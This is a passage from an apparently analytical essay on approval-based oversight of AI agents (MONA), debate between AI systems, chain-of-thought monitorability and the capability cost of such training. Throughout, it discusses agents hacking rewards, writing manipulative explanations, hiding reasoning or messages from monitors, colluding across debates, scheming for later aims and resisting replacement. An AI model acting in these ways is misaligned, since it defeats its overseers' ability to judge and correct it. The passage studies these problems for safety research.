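If the auditor's ratings have a correlation of 0.9 with the proposals' true quality, the auditor gets most of the benefit a perfect judge would. At a correlation of 0.2, the top-rated proposal is typically only slightly better than average, and about a quarter of the time it is worse. An auditor who understands this little gains more from understanding the proposals better than from seeing more of them. Doubling the correlation raises the expected quality of the top-rated proposal by 0.65 standard deviations, while making the pool a thousand times larger raises it by only 0.32.

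In Byrnes's version, the pool contains one useful proposal and the rest achieve nothing. Suppose the auditor's scores for the useless proposals have a standard deviation of 1, and the useful one scores 1 higher on average. In a pool of 1,000, the useful proposal gets the highest score about 1.7% of the time, which is seventeen times better than chance but still far too low for running a project. To get the highest score half the time, it has to score about 3.2 standard deviations above the typical useless proposal, or about 4.9 in a pool of a million.

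But an agent built on a language model can start with better options than a million emails that look alike. The model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including a lot of engineering, and its first suggestions are usually sensible. If one of five suggestions would help, the same weak auditor, who sees a difference of only one standard deviation, picks it about half the time. Byrnes's test is therefore hardest for systems that have to discover what to do through training. The auditor needs to contribute less when a system begins with good suggestions, though those suggestions will mostly resemble what people would have done.

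The formula assumes that proposals arrive at random, but a trained agent produces more of whatever the auditor approved before. Proposals that look good for bad reasons therefore become more common, and the correlation falls. Something similar happened with Choudhury's household agent, whose success rate dropped while the fixed overseer's scores kept rising. The formula also uses a normal curve, which makes very large misjudgements extremely rare. If the auditor sometimes greatly overrates a worthless proposal, the highest scores in a large pool will mostly be such mistakes. Average quality is also a poor measure of danger, because one disastrous proposal counts the same as several that merely waste time.

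A high correlation between approval and quality can also hide an auditor's failure to approve the plans that the legibility ceiling excludes. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 in a large pool of proposals, and one proposal in every thousand is replaced with a counterpart of move 37. Each counterpart's quality is six standard deviations above average, but the auditor rates it one standard deviation below average. The correlation falls only to about 0.88, so a developer who tested the auditor on a sample would see nothing wrong, even though the auditor would almost never choose the best proposals in the pool.

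Proponents reply that judging is often easier than generating. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check in a few seconds that 83 × 97 is a solution. When a proposal comes with evidence that settles its value, the correlation is close to 1 and the auditor can reject a million wrong answers as easily as ten. Debate between AI systems and formal proof checking are attempts to provide such evidence for harder questions. The bolt email comes with no such evidence. The auditor can quickly verify that the email is polite, relevant and easy to send, but the value of its question depends on the rest of the design.

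### Cleverer but less informed

An overseer who is more intelligent than the agent won't necessarily judge its work correctly, because they may still not know what the agent knows. Christiano calls this the informed oversight problem. In a standard example of plagiarism, an agent has to write an original story but instead copies one from a library of a million books. The agent knows which book it used, but an overseer who has never read that book can't tell from the story that it is a copy, even if they are a far better critic. The agent's records would let the overseer open one book instead of searching through half a million on average to find the original.

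This makes the induction behind iterated amplification more demanding than it first appears. An overseer made up of a person and many copies of the previous agent may reason better than the new agent and still lack a fact the new agent used. Christiano proposed giving the overseer access to the agent's internal computation. That access therefore has to provide whatever the agent knows that bears on whether the action is good.

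The same ignorance can make an overseer miss a plan's faults or its merits. The overseer scores the email too low if the agent asked about tempering because it had noticed a weak joint, and too high if the agent copied the story. The laser standard is an especially awkward case because the overseer doesn't know how sure the agent is, and learning more about laser safety wouldn't tell them.

An agent could help the overseer by explaining its plan, but training may make the explanation misleading. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to argue for an action before the overseer scores it. They note that this leaves MONA's basic incentives intact but can make single-step reward hacking more likely, because the agent can optimise the explanation too. Byrnes expects explanations to grow more elaborate during training and gradually become subtly manipulative, and plainly false where auditors can't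 check the claims. He considers this much less serious than an agent that manipulates people into helping it escape.

An explanation helps an overseer approve a plan only to the extent that the overseer can check the explanation. If the agent cites a trade fair, the overseer can easily look up the dates. If the agent cites a weak joint, the overseer can check the claim as long as the agent can point to a drawing and a load calculation. If the agent can only report that many small signs together suggest a problem, the overseer has to trust the agent or reject the plan.

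### How much reasoning overseers can still see

Unlike Byrnes's auditor, overseers of language model agents can often read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The agent may produce this text while working on the problem, whereas it writes an explanation to win approval. A note such as "the joint near the engine looks marginal, so tempering matters" would supply the missing context. A passage in which the agent works out the laser limit correctly would show that it doesn't need the standard.

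The structure of most current models gives some reason to expect such notes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, processes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack, and the model can return a result from a later layer to an earlier one only by writing a token and reading it again. If a model has 100 layers and each can carry out one step that depends on the step before, a chain of 1,000 such steps has to pass through the text at least nine times. Long reasoning therefore leaves traces, though people may not be able to follow them, and short reasoning may leave none.

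The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release and tracks their monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, which the institute had warned of in May. The technical report behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

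One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working, with difficulty expressed as the time a strong competition student would need. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested before it. Both figures are estimates of problem difficulty, not of how long the model took.

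Another group ran Astra on a wider set of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without written reasoning, the model completes tasks of probably 15 to 40 minutes half the time, though the length could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. The paper also cites AISI's figure for mathematics as 30 minutes, not 40, so the exact number is uncertain, but the increase is clear. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

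Better training explains part of the change. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models become better at reasoning without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, or when their architecture changes in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect indicators of monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. This is a problem for approval-based oversight because the improvements that help an agent form good plans also let it form more of those plans where the overseer cannot see.

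These results strengthen Byrnes's context argument, which had seemed weaker for language model agents because they leave a readable record. If a model can do the equivalent of half an hour's work without writing it down, it could choose the bolt question for reasons that appear nowhere in the record. But a competition problem is self-contained, while a judgement about a bolt may draw on months of correspondence and test results that do exist in writing. The tests show how much a model can work out silently, but they don't measure how often an agent's decisive reasons are missing from its text.

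Monitoring an agent's reasoning can also change that reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less when told they were being monitored. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when an action requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

Developers may be able to reverse some of it deliberately. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. If an agent is equally likely to approve or refuse a loan, reasoning that makes the decision certain carries one bit of information, while reasoning that fits both decisions equally well carries none.

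The method improved monitorability in all three tested models whose reasoning had become less informative, each for a different reason. It also made unsafe responses easier for monitors to predict in models without this damage. But reasoning that helps a monitor predict what an agent will do doesn't always explain why. If an agent writes only "I will now email the bolt supplier", the overseer can predict the next action but has been given no reason to approve it.

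Bakker and Anwar designed their method to avoid training a model against its monitor, and approval makes that difficult. If the overseer gives a step a higher score when the reasoning reads well, training rewards such reasoning whether or not the agent relied on it. If the overseer ignores the reasoning, the overseer is in the same position as Byrnes's auditor. A developer could separate the two uses by having the overseer score only the proposed step while someone else reads the reasoning and decides whether the step may go ahead. That would stop some bad plans whose faults appear only in the reasoning. It wouldn't raise the score of the bolt email, because the overseer who sets the score would never see why the agent wanted to send it.

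## Can AI assistance let people judge plans beyond their own understanding?

Proponents answer the objection about understanding mainly by making the overseer a person plus AI helpers. The auditor who has to score the bolt email, for example, could have helpers search the project's record, redo its calculations and argue about what it leaves out. Such a team might recognise the merit of plans far above the person's own legibility ceiling.

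In 2020, Ngo asked how anyone could supervise an agent to a superhuman level at a game like Go. Shah replied that the overseer would be slower than the agent but more capable, as in iterated amplification. He expected agents trained this way to surpass people but not their overseers. The agents could still propose ideas that the overseer hadn't had, as long as the overseer would have come up with them eventually.

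The reply assumes that judging work is easier than doing it, which is more true of some kinds of work than others. Caleb Biddulph, a co-author of the MONA paper, observes that people who write fiction badly can often tell good fiction from bad. He thinks martial arts are different because they put a person's body in unfamiliar positions that the person probably can't assess. Long plans can also lead to situations nobody has seen before, so they may be more like martial arts than fiction.

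### How debate works

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers to a question and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each system gains by exposing flaws in the other's case. The premise is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honest arguments tend to win, and the judge's verdict can serve as a training signal even on questions the judge couldn't answer alone.

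Debate lets a judge evaluate a plan while checking very little of it. Suppose the workshop plan depends on ten claims, each of which depends on ten more, and so on for four levels, which makes 10,000 facts at the bottom. A debater who thinks the plan is bad picks the weakest of the first ten claims, then the weakest of the ten beneath it, and continues down. After four choices, only one fact is left in dispute, such as whether the hotel's cancellation deadline falls before the final headcount. The judge checks that fact and decides the debate on it. The judge can skip the other 9,999 facts only if the challenger can tell which claims are weak.

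This helps with Byrnes's aeroplane project, where an auditor needed about 13 hours of reading to understand the point of an email about tempering. A debater with access to the record can quote the line where the agent noted a weak joint. It can't do this if the agent didn't write down its reasons, because the judge would have nothing to look up.

### Debating each next step

In the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, one reader asked how MONA would train a general agent that uses a computer. The reader imagined a trillion actions of ten tokens each, with three models using 10,000 tokens per action to argue for it, argue against it and judge it. The debates would then take a thousand times as many tokens as the actions. Shah answered that an ordinary person or language model could oversee an agent this weak without debate. He recommended steps of about 100 actions, which would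 reduce the ratio to ten to one, although larger steps would presumably need longer debates.

Another commenter worked out a more detailed scheme for agents at or slightly above human level:

1. A person sees a problem, an intended solution, part of the agent's chain of thought and two possible next steps.
2. Two debaters argue over which step is better until the person is convinced.
3. A judge model learns to imitate the person's choices, and each debater learns to convince the judge that its assigned step is better.
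4. The judge's score for a step becomes the approval in MONA training. People keep supplying choices as the models improve.

A debater might point out that a step that looks insightful only rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier, or that an irrelevant step may contain a hidden message. The commenter also wanted raters to reward readability. If the agent makes a leap the rater can't follow, the rater should prefer many small steps to the same conclusion, even when the leap is correct.

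This preference deliberately builds the rater's limits into the score. It would also teach the agent to leave a fuller record, which debaters need. Relying on an intended solution is a bigger problem, because nobody has one for a plan that people couldn't have devised. The commenter acknowledged that the scheme works only if the person and the debaters together are hard enough to hack, but thought this was a fairly safe assumption for agents below superhuman level with chains of thought under a million tokens.

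### People and models as judges

Researchers have mostly tested simpler kinds of debate, in which the judge rules on one claim or one answer. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technical developments. They recruited 507 non-experts, about half of whom started with a false belief about the general topic. Each person chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single copy argued for one statement, true or false, and answered the person's questions.

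| Judge and form of help | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Guessing between two statements would be right half the time, so 57.6% is a weak basis for approving anything irreversible. Training, however, can average over many verdicts. If 101 people were each right 57.6% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. In the study, small groups whose votes were weighted by confidence were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Individuals who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they supplied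 only about a quarter of the judgements.

The gap in ability between debaters and judge doesn't explain the pattern in the table. It was large both for people, who improved, and for the small open model Gemma, which got much worse. When the researchers instructed some models to hold false beliefs about a topic, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. A developer who wants an automated judge would have to test the specific model they plan to use.

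*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports better results for AI judges. On claims about COVID-19, models playing people of various backgrounds judged correctly 78.5% of the time with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. The human judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but those who already held mainstream beliefs gained the most, so debate may be least helpful to the overseers who most need correcting.

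The debaters also need to know something that the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues cite work by Elasky and others (2026) in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Approval also differs from choosing between two options, because both proposed steps may be bad. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a judge that rates each debater separately and can reject both. In one transcript it does so, with 70% confidence in each verdict.

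*Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging with AI help, found it hard to assist someone who has already seen the output of a system they know to be usually right. Suppose an agent's proposals are good 90% of the time. A person who accepts everything is right 90% of the time. A person who catches 60% of the bad proposals but wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones is right less often:

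0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87

By this measure the checking did harm, but when approval is used to train an agent, a judge's ability to separate good steps from bad ones matters more than how often the judge is right. The person who accepts everything gives every proposal the same score, so the agent learns nothing from it. The checker's verdicts have a correlation of about 0.42 with the truth, so training on them would push the agent in the right direction.

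### Training against a judge with a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from a Google DeepMind group that included Shah, tracked this same correlation while training a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller, frozen model, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, judged the solutions. In ordinary training, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. In debate training, the model being trained also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

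Without a critic, the solver learned to make wrong answers convincing. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less and less correlated with the truth. With a critic, the correlation held for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

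(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Kenton and colleagues care more about the stability of debate training than about the two extra points. Accuracy stayed near its peak for many steps, which matters because developers who can't measure true accuracy don't know when to stop training. A weaker judge led to faster hacking, but letting the solver answer the critic made up for this.

The gain vanished when critiques had no length limit. Critics wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept critics from explaining themselves fully. The researchers suspect that debate training teaches players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and others, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic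 learned to win with spurious objections.

Convincing a judge with one polished output is a single-step reward hack, a kind that MONA doesn't prevent, and in these studies a critic made it less rewarding. But the studies all tested single claims or answers, not long plans. In the mathematics experiment, the judge assessed only the final answer, which was already right or wrong when the judge saw it. An overseer who scores a hotel deposit or a question about steel has to judge what that step will make possible later. Kenton and colleagues list long records of coding agents' work among the tasks where methods like debate are most needed, but they didn't test any.

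### What a checked proof settles

Mathematics provides the clearest case of people accepting work they couldn't have produced. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6. The result implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. According to the same post, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. OpenAI also released a formal version for Lean, a program that checks whether every line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. A reader who trusts Lean and confirms that the formal statement expresses the conjecture can accept the result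 without following the argument.

Lean can verify a finished proof, but an overseer using approval has to score a step before its result exists. Suppose an agent halfway through such a project proposes to spend the next week on a strange new construction. Lean can confirm each lemma the agent has proved so far, but the lemmas could all be correct even if the attempt leads nowhere. To reward the proposal, the overseer would have to see its promise in advance, and an expert who had spent years on other approaches might well miss it.

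Developers could avoid this by treating the whole proof as one step. The checker's verdict would then depend only on what the agent submitted, so it could be used as a score under MONA. But rewarding the agent for finished proofs would work equally well under ordinary training, because a formal proof leaves little room for hacking. Proof checking therefore shows that people can verify work far beyond their own ability when they can state exactly what would count as success, which nobody can do for a good workshop or for most of the tasks intended for long-horizon agents.

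In 2020, Ngo raised a related objection to debate. He expected that debates about which action to take would benefit greatly if the judge could refer to later outcomes. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether the bolt supplier will reply before the design is due. Waiting a week would settle the matter when more argument wouldn't, but a judge who has to approve the action beforehand can't wait.

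An overseer can recover part of this loss. MONA keeps the results of a step out of that step's own score, but the overseer scoring step 40 can see what steps 1 to 39 led to. A debater may point out that the same supplier took three weeks to answer at step 12, or that other projects had trouble with it, though the judge can't go back and lower the score for step 12. Past results are a good guide to suppliers and hotels, which agents deal with repeatedly. They are a much weaker guide to actions nobody has tried before, and Ngo's objection still largely applies to those.

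### Helpers that share the agent's errors

If the helpers are copies of the agent, they will tend to overlook whatever the agent overlooks. Carro and colleagues tested how much variety helps by giving models true or false beliefs about a topic and having them discuss a debate in panels of seven before each gave a final verdict. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels drawn from five different models, they abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference. Because the researchers planted the beliefs, the experiment measures how judges persuade each other, not which mistakes models naturally share.

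However, a helper that differs from the agent may not know what the agent knows. Christiano's answer is to combine the two. In December 2022, he and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, discussed how to supervise a planning AI. In the version they settled on, one network both proposes plans and answers questions about them. A person asks the supervising part about a plan's likely effects, then scores both the plan and the accuracy of the answers. Both parts learn from the same experience.

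Alfour asked what would happen if the planner learned to plan years ahead while the supervisor remained reliable only about the next day. The supervisor and the person would then approve a plan whose harm came later than they could predict. Christiano asked how the planner could gain this ability without the supervisor gaining it too. Alfour suggested that the planner might search the internet for techniques and try them until one worked. Christiano replied that the supervisor would see the same results. He argued that the supervisor's answers don't all have to be correct, only at least as accurate as the beliefs the planner acts on.

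If this worked, the supervisor could tell the auditor why the agent cares about tempering, even if the agent had never written the reason down. Christiano said his own research concentrated on cases where it fails because the planner implicitly understands something that the supervisor doesn't use in its answers. He expected training to favour reporting the planner's beliefs unless some other way of answering scored better. But a person does the scoring, and may score an answer that fits their existing beliefs higher than a true one. The supervisor also learns from how earlier plans turned out, so results can still affect the approval through retraining.

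A shared network makes collusion easier as well. Kenton and colleagues' experiment was zero-sum, so the critic and solver had nothing to gain from a deal within one debate. They could gain from a deal across debates, in which the critic lets a bad step pass in return for a later favour, but only if training gave credit for later rewards. Developers could prevent that by training the debaters myopically. Neither zero-sum scoring nor myopic training works on models with goals other than a high score. Christiano considered this one of the two main ways his scheme could fail, along with evaluations that aren't good enough. A model might earn high ratings in training only so that it can pursue its own aims later, and copies of it could share those aims.

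### When the honest case is too long

A critic can be honest, independent and right about a plan and still lose the debate. Suppose the agent defends an engine design with an argument of 200 steps, one of which is wrong. The critic can tell that the conclusion is false, perhaps because similar engines have failed, but can't find the faulty step. If it challenges a step at random, it has a one in 200 chance of picking the faulty one. Otherwise the judge examines a sound step and sides with the agent. Researchers call this kind of argument an obfuscated argument. It prevents the critic from narrowing the dispute to the flaw, which is how debate spares the judge from checking every step.

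Carro and colleagues cite a 2025 protocol by Jonah Brown-Cohen and others that is meant to reduce the problem. One side breaks its claim into parts, and the critic estimates how likely each part is to be true. The critic can then express a general doubt without having to identify the false part. So far the case for this protocol is theoretical.

The word limits are a problem even when the critic knows exactly what is wrong. An engineer might need only 150 words to see why the tempering temperature matters for a certain joint. An overseer without that background would first need an explanation of tempering, the loads on the joint and how such joints fail. Yet the mathematics experiment suggests that a judge given longer arguments may start rewarding length. Developers could divide a long case into debates over claims small enough to argue briefly, but somebody would still have to judge whether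 those claims together support the plan.

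## Is an agent limited to approved actions capable enough to matter?

Critics see problems with both weak and capable overseers when an agent is trained on approval. With a weak overseer, the agent has little reason to learn multi-step hacks, but it also never learns the good plans that the overseer fails to recognise, so it falls behind agents trained on outcomes. To catch up, it needs an overseer who predicts results far better, but such an overseer may approve hacks along with discoveries, as the imagined prediction market did with the loan summaries. If both objections are right, approval-based oversight is safe only when the resulting agent is not capable enough to compete with agents trained on outcomes.

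In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes imagines two companies. One insists on approval-based training, the safer method, and the other uses whatever methods produce the most powerful AI. The alignment tax is the amount by which the second company's AI outperforms the first's. A company might willingly accept a small tax, but most customers would choose the competitor if the tax were large.

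On long tasks, small differences in judgement can add up to a large difference in success rates. Suppose a project succeeds only if all 20 of its steps go right. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of its projects, while one that manages 90% finishes only 12%. The relative gap narrows if agents can repair their mistakes. If both agents notice and fix half of them, the figures become 60% and 36%. Shah expects agents to repair many of their mistakes. In the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, he argued that an overseer who carelessly approves a wrong click will then approve going back, and is unlikely to repeat the mistake straight away. He expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful.

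### How large is the tax?

Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent will score lower than an ordinary agent almost by definition, because ordinary training maximises the total measured reward and MONA doesn't. But the measured reward may not be what anyone wants. In their coding task, the MONA agents scored lower than ordinary agents on the tests the agents wrote themselves, but higher on separate tests. An agent can therefore be more useful despite a lower measured reward, although a customer who compares products by that faulty measure will still pick the wrong one. In chess or formal proof, where the measure is nearly perfect, any shortfall is a real loss.

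Nobody in this debate has measured how much capability an agent loses on realistic tasks when it is limited to approved actions. One reader of the post by Farquhar and colleagues asked for tests on tasks that hadn't been chosen because they were easy to hack. A co-author replied that they had tried more realistic settings at the start, but had struggled to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. The core team has since moved on to other projects. The agents that Heath trained with learned overseers did badly, but their training was too short to settle the question.

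Conflicts between steps could also make the agent less capable. Another reader compared the MONA agent to an economic model in which each generation maximises its own welfare. One generation may undo the last one's work, or bind the next to a policy it wouldn't have chosen. Similarly, the workshop agent might sign an exclusive catering contract because it looks good today, then find a week later that the best hotel doesn't admit outside caterers. The reply was that the overseer is supposed to prevent such conflicts by scoring each step on how well it fits into a long plan, but that they could arise if the overseer is bad enough.

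Byrnes thinks the tax will be very large and "potentially infinite", meaning that an advanced system trained this way might achieve nothing of significance. His reasons are the difficulties of auditing, mainly that the auditor lacks the agent's knowledge of the project. He expects such a project to go worse than if the auditor had done the work, unless each audit repeats much of the agent's work.

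This verdict, like Byrnes's arguments about auditing, assumes brain-like systems that learn as they go and auditors who can't read a system's internal state. Byrnes was writing in 2023, and he thought the tax might be zero or even negative for the AI of that time, because those systems were poor at figuring things out and at learning from their mistakes. He told readers who expected advanced AI to resemble language model agents to form their own opinions.

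Language model agents have since taken on much more work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI tools wrote about 90% of proposed code changes at one software company by April 2026. Such agents start with a great deal of human knowledge and often leave a written record, so Byrnes's verdict doesn't directly apply to them. He still holds it for the systems he has in mind. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he again rejected MONA mainly because he thinks it would leave an AI too weak.

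### A more modest aim

Byrnes reports that Karnofsky never meant the method as a complete solution. Karnofsky wanted to stop developers from accidentally rewarding dangerous behaviour, such as quietly acquiring money or influence. He accepted that an AI could still develop bad goals in other ways, but thought this "noticeably less likely" than trouble from rewarding the pursuit of unintended outcomes.

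By that standard, an approval-trained agent can be less capable than the best agent available, as long as it does enough useful work to be worth having and the training method removes one likely cause of disaster. Byrnes agrees that the method removes this cause, so he and Karnofsky disagree about how much danger is left and how much useful work the agent could still do.

Byrnes worries more that an agent may acquire long-term goals even if every training signal concerns only its next step. To score well, the agent has to predict what the auditor will approve, which depends partly on what the auditor expects to happen later. An agent that forms its own expectations about the future, and comes to prefer some futures to others, will therefore tend to do well in audits. If the workshop agent came to want full rooms, for instance, it would propose sensible deposits and invitations, and training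 would strengthen the preference. The preference would cause trouble only when filling rooms conflicted with the overseer's wishes, and a capable agent might then do serious harm before anyone could correct it. When Byrnes repeated this concern in 2025, Shah agreed that it was possible but said it supported a conclusion like "this might happen", not that the method was doomed. Outcome-based training can also produce unwanted goals, so the objection weakens the case for approval without giving developers a reason to prefer training on outcomes.

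### Could a stronger overseer close the gap?

Some critics of short-sighted training argue that a plan can reliably bring about a chosen result a year from now only if the agent or its overseer has reasoned about that year. An agent that did this reasoning would be the kind of far-sighted planner that developers were trying to avoid, and an overseer that did it would need the same scrutiny.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers this argument in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). He imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. They ask an AI for plans and then for next steps as circumstances change. The AI cares only about the reward for its latest suggestion. If the person can recognise a good next step, the AI's best way to earn that reward is to suggest steps that will actually make the money. The AI then reasons about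 the whole year without caring how it turns out. If the person can be fooled, they get plans that look good but don't work, which Carlsmith considers much less dangerous than plans designed to help an AI take over.

The example assumes that the overseer can recognise unethical plans as well as unprofitable ones. Carlsmith admits that some tasks may be too hard for people to check, and that a system trained this way might still be too weak compared with one trained directly on long-term results. He also worries that someone could easily turn such a system into a dangerous long-term planner. But he points out that a lot of valuable work, including much of the research needed to make AI safe, consists of short pieces that people can inspect, such as a paper, an experiment or a search for bugs in a program. An agent that fell well behind on year-long business projects could still matter a great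 deal for this kind of work.

If an agent's capability depends entirely on the overseer's ability to recognise good steps, a machine overseer could perhaps choose the steps itself. A reader of the post by Farquhar and colleagues proposed testing this by comparing a MONA agent with its overseer acting alone. The reader saw three possible results. The agent might learn to do what the overseer would have done anyway, or it might learn impressive but useless actions, in which case the developer would be better off with the overseer. The training would be worthwhile only if the agent found useful actions that the overseer would have missed.

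The co-author replied that the experiments looked like the last of these. In both language-model tasks, the agent and the model scoring its first step began as copies of the same model, so the agent's performance at the start shows roughly what the overseer could have done alone. The agent's true performance then rose during training. The co-author added two qualifications. The agents also learned from other feedback, such as whether the program passed its tests and whether the loan decision was correct. And in the coding task, only the agent was told to be a bad programmer, so the overseer started out stronger than the agent. He was willing to bet that the result would hold for a capable model without much previous training in coding.

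The first qualification matters more than the reply suggests, because MONA allows an agent to learn from the immediate result of its final step. Some or all of the improvement could have come from that result rather than from the overseer's approval. Rewarding the agent only for approval and comparing it with the same overseer acting alone would separate the two effects.

There is still good reason to expect an agent limited to approved actions to do better than its overseer would alone. Suppose the overseer would book the first suitable hotel that comes to mind, which is worth 5. An agent that has telephoned 400 hotels can propose one worth 8, and the overseer only has to recognize that it is better. Farquhar and colleagues describe imitating an expert as zero steps of improvement and MONA as one step. The gain is largest when good proposals are hard to find but easy to judge, and it disappears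 when the overseer can't tell that the agent's proposal is better.

The second half of the dilemma is therefore weaker than it appears. The hacks return if the overseer improves by predicting the measured result more accurately, but not if it improves by better understanding what a step is worth. Developers who want to catch up quickly will find the first kind of improvement easier to achieve, because they can check predictions against measured results but have no comparable way to check judgments of a step's worth.

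### When reviewers can't keep up

Even a good overseer has limited time. Suppose developers train an agent on 10,000 practice projects of 200 steps each, and people audit one step in a hundred. At five minutes each, the 20,000 audits would take about 1,700 hours, less than one person's working year. If each audit instead required the 13 hours of reading that Byrnes's aeroplane project might demand, they would take 260,000 hours, or about 130 working years.

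Code review gives some idea of what happens when proposals arrive faster than people can judge them. A study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. It examined 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The company reached the target after ten months, and reviewing changed considerably during that time.

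| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. The total amount of careful judgement therefore grew only as the number of reviewers did. If the percentages and volumes cover the same periods, the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

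The study examined the acceptance of finished work rather than the training of agents, and it covered only one company, which was unusually keen on AI. Quality didn't visibly suffer, and developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes. However, He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. Still, AI developers whose approval scores arrive too slowly can be expected to respond as the company did, by handing more of the judging to AI and spending less time on the rest, which would unintentionally weaken the overseer.

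Automated help may not relieve human overseers, either. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590. Those who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. About 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards broader matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. A human overseer's judgement is most valuable on such matters, but interviewees also described fatigue and shallow reviews. One of the remedies they found most helpful was making authors do more checking before they submit code. An agent could do the same by testing its own proposal and attaching the evidence, as long as the overseer can verify it.

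Some companies avoid human review instead. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." A developer who works this way has no human approval to train on, and will find even a light form of approval-based oversight burdensome by comparison.

### Why companies don't already use it

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025 on the assumption that developers could patch any hacks that turned up. Patching works only if, before serious damage occurs, somebody can notice the bad behaviour, correct it without breaking the agent, and switch the agent off and replace it. They expect these conditions to fail as agents become more capable, particularly if agents learn to copy themselves or resist being replaced. At that point, they write, MONA may be "necessary (but not sufficient)",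 since it would not prevent single-step hacks or goals that training didn't reward.

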